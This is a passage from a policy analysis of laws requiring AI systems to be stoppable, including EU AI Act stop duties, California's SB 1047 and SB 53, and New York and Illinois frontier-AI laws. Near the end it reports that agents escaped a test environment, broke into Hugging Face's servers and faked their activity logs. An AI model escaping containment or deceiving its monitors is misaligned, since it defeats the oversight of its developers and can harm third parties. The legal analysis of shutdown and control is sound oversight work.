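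Remote control also depends on a working connection. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore requires the maker of a driverless car to monitor the communication link continuously, over a redundant network, and to describe what happens if the link fails. The maker must also explain how the car will come to a controlled stop, away from moving traffic where practicable, after a dangerous failure of its automation.

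The department enforces the emergency duties mainly through permits. Under AB 1777, it cannot renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a wider operating area, unless the manufacturer certifies full compliance with those duties. Large trucks are exempt from this condition. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter a closed area, depending on the circumstances.

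California requires that individual cars can be stopped, and it can also order a whole fleet off the road. Under the deployment rules, the California DMV can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. It can suspend the permit or take a milder step, such as shrinking the fleet, limiting its hours or area, or requiring a person in each car. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in effect in the meantime. For less urgent violations, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice.

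### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

In January 2025 Daniel Zolnikov, a Montana state senator, introduced a bill that mainly protected the use of computers from government restriction but also contained a shutdown duty. Section 4 of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone who used an AI system to control critical infrastructure to ensure "the capability to disable the artificial intelligence system's control" and return to human control within a reasonable time. The user also had to test, and review every year, a plan for keeping the facility running without the AI.

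The Montana Legislature removed this duty before passing the bill, and its copy of the amendment shows that Zolnikov himself requested the change. The *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires only a reasonable risk management policy. The user must develop the policy "after deploying the system" and consider guidance in a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A plan written to satisfy federal requirements is enough. The act does not require anyone to test the policy or to include a means of stopping the system, and it sets no penalty for failing to write a policy.

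The enacted version also covers fewer systems. It applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act never defines "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether adjusting a turbine at a power plant counts.

A performance rule thus became a management rule within three months. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, and the codified text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), contains only the risk policy. Some summaries are out of date. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

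The deletion may also make a shutdown rule harder for a Montana agency to defend. The act allows state and local government to restrict the lawful use of computing only for a compelling interest. The bill as introduced listed the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the act lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still defend such a rule, but it would have lost its best argument from the text.

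### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Its stop duty covers "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in an annex to the act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or the safe operation of critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that already needs an independent check under EU law, such as a lift.

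Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, is responsible for this mechanism. It can build the measure into the product or specify one for the customer to put in place. The customer, which the act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a water company buys an AI system to run its pumps, for example, the vendor has to supply a way of stopping it, and the water company has to choose and train the staff who may use it. The act gives people affected by the system, such as the households that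 drink the water, no right to stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority if they have reason to think that a system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority can then order corrective action, a withdrawal or a recall. For high-risk systems, the act therefore requires a means of shutdown, obliges deployers to use it when they suspect such a risk, and allows authorities to order a shutdown.

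The stop duty is loose. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and "a similar procedure" could be a menu option or a telephone call to the server room. Article 14 has no time limit, whereas the EU's rule for trading firms requires immediate cancellation of orders. A provider has some freedom to argue that a slow procedure is good enough for a slow system. That seems right for software that ranks job applications overnight, but much less so for software that controls a pump.

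#### What counts as a safe state

The act does not define "safe state". Safety engineers use the term for a condition in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk, which varies by machine. A power press is safe when it is stopped, but stopping a ventilator would kill the patient, so its safe state is probably a simple fixed rhythm with an alarm sounding. Cutting off the water company's software might leave a valve open, so a better design would hold the last safe setting and hand control to the staff. Recruitment software could stop and leave every undecided application in a queue for a human to read, provided it had not already sent some of the rejections.

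Designers also have to consider whether the system will correctly identify which safe state it needs. The Cruise taxi was designed to stay put after a serious frontal collision and pull over after a lesser one. It pulled over when it should have stayed put because it had misjudged what it hit. A person with a stop button could have corrected the error only by understanding the scene before the car moved.

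#### Harmonised standards

The EU expects technical standards to supply the missing detail, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is called harmonised, and the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirement. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then produce their own evidence that they comply, which usually costs more. A standard for Article 14 could say how to identify a safe state for a given kind of system and how to test that the stop function reaches it.

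The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. Draft prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, along with logging and transparency. The programme's first draft to reach public comment, at the end of October 2025, covered quality management rather than human oversight. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even when a standard is finished, providers who follow it are not legally presumed to comply until the Commission publishes the standard's reference.

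These delays were the Commission's main reason for proposing in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. The resulting amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act is in force, but Article 14's stop duty does not yet apply to anyone. California passed AB 1777 after the EU adopted the AI Act, but that law's time limits took effect 17 months before the first of the new European dates.

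Waiting for the standards is defensible, since a provider can hardly prove that its system halts in a safe state while experts still disagree about what that means. But until the standards are ready, high-risk systems can operate without a stop mechanism unless another law requires one.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers must supply documentation and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this. The chapter does not require a stop button or an equivalent. If someone builds a high-risk system on top of a general-purpose model, the stop duty falls on the provider of that system.

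The chapter's enforcement rules instead let the Commission issue shutdown orders. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model. Article 93 then lets it request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to meet its legal obligations, to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

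Article 93 makes serious concern a condition for requesting that a provider reduce a risk, but does not repeat that condition for withdrawal and recall. The trigger for the harshest measures is therefore the least clearly defined. EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately, and a court could review its decision. The Commission may also begin with a structured dialogue, in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

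Article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026, allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 93 does not require any particular technical means. The provider of a hosted model can comply by blocking access from the EU, as companies already do when they delay a product there. The provider of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can only stop offering the file. The act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so it is uncertain what recalling model weights would involve. All three measures concern availability on the market, and none clearly applies to internal use.

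### Emergency stops under the Machinery Regulation

European law on machines is far more specific about stopping. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires most machines to have one or more emergency stop devices. A worker must be able to see and reach the device quickly, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Once pressed, the device must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The stop function must work in every operating mode.

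The regulation makes an exception where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. It also treats the device only as a backup to other safeguards. Both points would apply well to AI, where a stop button can seem to eliminate a danger that it only reduces.

New provisions cover machines that learn or move on their own. A containment rule requires the control system of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep it within its defined task and space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. A mobile machine that works autonomously, such as a driverless tractor, needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it or send it to a safe position.

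An inspector could check most of the Machinery Regulation's stop requirements by pressing the button and watching the machine. The requirements can be this exact because a dangerous machine has moving parts in a known place. Article 14 of the AI Act also has to cover software that may harm someone by refusing them a loan, so the drafters could not have copied the stop button requirements without deciding what the button should do in such cases.

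### China and South Korea

China regulates AI mostly as a source of information. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If people use the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn them, limit what they can do, or suspend or end their service. The authorities can order a provider to suspend the whole service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, let the authorities suspend functions such as new user registrations when they find a major information security risk.

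These rules create shutdown orders and duties to block particular outputs or users. They imply that a provider has a filter or a switch, because it could not promptly stop generating an output without one. But neither text requires a tested mechanism for stopping a model or mentions a model that escapes its operator's control. An article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law from 1 January 2026 calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision in general terms but creates no stop duty.

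South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care, energy and hiring, must provide for human management and supervision. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. A regulator could interpret either duty as including the ability to stop the system, but the act has no explicit stop requirement like the one in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act.

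The act does allow the science ministry to order a company to stop or correct a violation. If running the system were itself the violation, the order could amount to a shutdown. A company that ignored it would face a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

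## California's SB 1047 and the meaning of "full shutdown", 2024

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a safety pledge that newspapers called a kill switch. Three months later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its drafters had written four definitions of "full shutdown" while deciding which copies of a model a company should be able to stop.

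### The Seoul commitments

Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In a report carried by Newsday, the Associated Press wrote that in extreme cases they "will have to hit the kill switch". According to the headline of Das (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to "add a 'kill switch' to AI".

According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise concerns the decision to develop or deploy, so a company could keep it by never training the model. The text does not mention a mechanism for stopping a model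 that is already running. If "deploy" includes continuing to offer a model, a company that discovered an intolerable risk after release would have to withdraw the model, but the pledge does not require it to prepare a way to do so in advance.

*Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) also used the phrase, but explained it as a policy of halting development. It noted that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they explain why. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories.

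### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that training the most advanced models then available had taken about a tenth as many operations.

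The bill also covered some fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation or by a new law.

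Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model "controlled by a developer"
- all derivatives of a covered model that the developer controlled

Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software. A developer that served a model to customers, used another copy for its own research and was training a successor would have needed to be able to stop all three. The definition therefore covered internal use, which the European Commission's power to restrict models on the market does not clearly extend to. The definition did not require deletion, so the developer could have kept the weights in storage.

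The bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and most fine-tuning costs far less. Read literally, the bill might therefore have exempted a developer's own lightly fine-tuned copies from the shutdown requirement. A court could probably have avoided this result by treating such a copy as the covered model itself, or as a copy combined with other software, which also counted as a derivative.

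SB 1047 set no time limit for "promptly", so an auditor could have timed a shutdown but would have had no figure to compare the result with. By contrast, AB 1777, the driverless-car law that California adopted two days before the veto, gives companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency call.

### When to use it, and what happened if a developer did not comply

The bill left the decision to shut down mostly to the developer. It required each developer to write a safety protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to review that protocol every year. The developer also had to publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General the complete one on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance annually. The bill thus combined a performance rule, which required the ability to shut down, with a management rule, which required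 a plan for when to do so.

The bill required a developer enacting a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company used the model to balance its grid, for example, the developer might have warned the company first or stopped that copy last. The bill left open whether the risk of a blackout could justify leaving that copy running.

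No agency could order a shutdown under the bill. The February version had expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights. The final text dropped both remedies, but the Attorney General could still ask for an injunction, which a court might have used to stop a model.

The bill's fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. A developer that never built the switch would mainly have risked an injunction if no such harm or threat resulted. If harm did follow, the Attorney General would have had to show that the missing switch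 caused it, the same difficulty a plaintiff suing for negligence would have.

### The duty on computing clusters

Developers often train models on someone else's machines, so the bill put a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters. A cluster counted as large if it could, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

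When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and assess whether they intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". This covered every model the customer had on the operator's machines, including small ones. The shutdown duty was probably the easier one to meet, since a cloud company can cut off a customer's machines without knowing what runs on them.

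If a developer trained a model on a rented cluster, both the developer and the cluster's operator would therefore have had a shutdown switch. The operator's switch would have been useful if the developer's failed or the developer was unwilling to use it. The fines for operators were low, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million cap for related violations.

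### Four definitions of a full shutdown

The definition changed because of open-weight models. The table compares the versions.

| Version | What had to stop | Whose copies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives | Those in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June | The same | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except models obtained under a standard licence |
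| 18 June, committee proposal | "Any of" training, the covered model and its derivatives | For derivatives, only those the developer controlled |
| August, final | "All of" training, the covered model and its derivatives | For the model and its derivatives, only those the developer controlled |

The California Legislature kept the February wording of its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) unchanged in the amended version of 16 April. "A person" could be any individual or company, so on a literal reading, a developer had to be able to stop its model on every computer in the world. The phrase could also be read more narrowly to mean whoever was carrying out the shutdown, but a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights could hardly rely on that reading.

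A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot literally meet the duty, because it cannot shut down other people's copies, and users may be able to remove a built-in switch. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the duty would make it harder for developers to release open models and that developers might be liable for uses they could not control. It found the licence exception of 5 June hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

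The committee limited the shutdown duty to what developers controlled. In its analysis, it explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself. It assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the committee's wording required the ability to stop "any of" the listed things, which might have let a developer comply by being able to stop only one. It also failed to say that the developer had to control the covered model itself. The final text corrected both points. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) accurately described the resulting duty as covering models that firms "directly control".

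### An example with released weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million, and publishes the weights. A start-up downloads them and runs the model for its own customers on servers it rents from a cloud company.

The developer must be able to stop its training runs and the copies it operates itself, including any on rented machines. It does not have to be able to stop the start-up's copy. That might change if the developer kept some power over that copy, for example through a licence it could terminate. The final bill did not define "controlled", but a right to sue someone for continuing to run a model is much weaker than an ability to stop the model.

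The start-up has no shutdown duty, because it did not train the model and so is not a developer. It can switch off its own service, but the bill does not require it to have a tested way of doing so. But if it fine-tunes the model with 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $30 million, it becomes the developer of a new covered model and must have the full-shutdown capability in place before the fine-tuning starts.

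The cloud company's duty would apply only if the start-up rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The cloud company would then have to be able to shut down everything the start-up ran there. Renting a few servers to answer customers' questions would not trigger the duty. The bill did not specify the period over which to add up a customer's computing, so it is unclear whether the duty would cover a customer that ran steadily at 10^19 operations per second and passed 10^26 operations after about 116 days.

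So when a small business runs a published model on a modest amount of rented computing power, as is typical, the bill would not have required anyone to be able to shut the model down.

### What remained of the developer's responsibility

Limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled was reasonable, because requiring developers to shut down copies they couldn't control would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. But the limit also had the awkward effect of exempting the copies that were hardest to recall, those made from published weights, while a company that kept its model on its own servers had to be able to stop every copy.

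The bill dealt with this at release. A developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The prohibition also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The start-up's copy could therefore still affect the developer's liability, even though the developer was not required to be able to switch it off.

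The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm, rather than "automatically defaulting to the developer". Under the final text, liability largely depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so it was not automatic. A developer was also not responsible for harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. But the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a developer could not have used its licence to protect itself.

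Developers also have difficulty predicting, before release, how other people will modify a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, noted that the original developer stayed responsible for a model until somebody else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original computing power. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee concluded that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. Its remedy was to let regulators adjust the thresholds later, which would have changed who was responsible but would not have made modifications easier to predict.

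The shutdown amendment therefore only partly addressed the concerns of open-weight developers and of people worried about dangerous models. Developers would no longer have had to shut down copies outside their control, but they would still have had to predict misuse well enough to satisfy a court. If they predicted wrongly, the safeguard would have failed, because no one would have been required to keep a means of stopping those copies after release.

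### A bill without an accident

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, no AI system had caused anything close to the harms the bill addressed. The committee said the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Warnings from specialists helped prompt SB 1047, much as an accident prompts legislation in other cases. The committee's analysis cited a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also cited a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The group's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, then sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic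 Security California Action.

This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists have a proposal ready when politicians become interested. A committee analysis is decent evidence of the arguments lawmakers heard, though it cannot show why each of them voted as they did. The analysis opened with another letter, from current and former employees of AI companies, but that letter appeared in June 2024, when the bill was already before the legislature, so it could only have helped the bill along.

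The closest precedent is the Asilomar conference, but the biologists there asked for rules that would bind themselves. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement about extinction, but the company opposed the bill, Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it.

### The votes and the veto

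The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, before the committee rewrote the definition of a full shutdown. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the Assembly vote as 41 to 9.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for coverage. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

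Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. Still, he could demand evidence more easily because there had been no accident to cite.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown duty, and some of its arguments apply to that duty better than others. Where a model is used matters a great deal when a developer decides whether to stop it, but much less to whether the developer should be able to stop it. The point about smaller models is stronger, because regulators could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor, which the committee had conceded the Legislature might one day need to revisit. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California covering none. Newsom could also have argued that the bill gave a false sense of security because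 it required nobody to be able to stop published copies, but he did not.

Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Wiener's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a full-shutdown requirement.

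## State laws and codes that hold developers to their own safety plans, 2025 to 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and most of the leading developers have made comparable promises under a European code. A shutdown procedure can become binding under the state laws only if the developer chooses to include one in its plan.

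*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease that choice by making companies produce evidence about risks. Companies design the safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, but sets no minimum training cost. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's sponsors, to meet opponents' concerns, raised the revenue threshold from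 $100 million and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

A large developer's plan must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. The plan deals with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

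The law also applies to unreleased models. The plan must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that such a model will evade oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model, to test a way of doing so, or to decide in advance when it would. The word "shutdown" does not appear in the law. The closest requirement is the one on responding to incidents, and a company could probably satisfy it by describing how it would investigate and whom it would notify. The law also gives no one the power to order a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue for a financial penalty.

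### How a shutdown procedure becomes binding, and how it stops being binding

Suppose a company has an internal instruction that if a monitor detects an AI agent outside its test environment, the engineer on duty must stop all inference on the agent's model within 30 minutes. Nobody outside the company can enforce this instruction, and the engineers' manager can change it in an afternoon.

The company then copies the instruction into its published plan. SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its plan, so an engineer who takes two hours puts the company in breach. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, without having to prove that the breach was intentional. In effect, the company has written itself a more precise performance rule than SB 1047's "promptly".

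The company can also rewrite the rule in its plan. If it replaces "within 30 minutes" with "as soon as reasonably practicable", and the change is material, it must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid a weaker plan. Read literally, the law also lets the company work under the new plan before publishing it, so the public could be reading an outdated plan for up to a month.

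A precise promise carries a much greater risk of penalties than a vague one, so the law gives companies some reason to write vague plans. A cautious lawyer might advise against committing to a specific time limit, such as 30 minutes. A company may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Shutdown procedures are likely to be redacted, since a description of how to stop a model could help someone trying to keep it running. The company must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years, but outsiders cannot check whether it followed the redacted parts.

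### A dispute over ambiguous wording

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards required by the company's own safety plan. The model was the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the plan required safeguards for models with that rating, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

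OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

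Calvin has a point about timing, because OpenAI clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model, without first amending the plan. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety plan the same way. If they did not, a company could get some benefit from a strict-sounding plan while defending a lenient reading of it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as low: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". In September the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

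Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to catch violations. SB 53 does protect safety staff who report violations, which helps when a developer breaks an internal procedure that no outsider could observe.

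### Loss of control that injures nobody

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
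- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The third definition excludes any escape that a company contains before anyone is hurt. Senator Scott Wiener's office had described an earlier draft as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury.

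In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three definitions fit the attack poorly, because breaking into a company's servers does not normally injure anyone or destroy a billion dollars of property.

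The fourth is less clear-cut. The research group METR, which investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 exempts such deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, though Mission Local describes the law as exempting incidents in any evaluation. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the state could have argued that the incident was reportable if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the logs.

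After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 16 November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strict control over its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

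If Bonta wins, a court could order specific containment or shutdown measures, which nobody has the power to do under SB 53. The older statutes may therefore be more useful than the one written for AI, but only after an incident and a lawsuit.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that prohibition with duties similar to California's. It also lowered the fines and left out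 third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

New York is stricter than California in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, as Pozza and colleagues note. The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. The office might be able to specify how much detail a plan's section on incident response needs, but a rule requiring every developer to have a shutdown mechanism could go beyond what the law authorises.

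Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent party each year to audit their compliance. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the plan and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

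An auditor could test the 30-minute promise in the earlier example by asking for the records of past incidents, interviewing the engineers on duty and watching a drill. If the plan did not cover stopping a model, she would have no such promise to test. The company also chooses and pays her, which gives her a reason not to be too demanding.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with those who certify or audit AI systems. As introduced in 2025, neither required developers to be able to stop a model. The original SB 813 would have let the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. A certifying body could have required a working shutdown mechanism, although developers would have been free not to apply. The original AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI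 auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

### The EU code of practice

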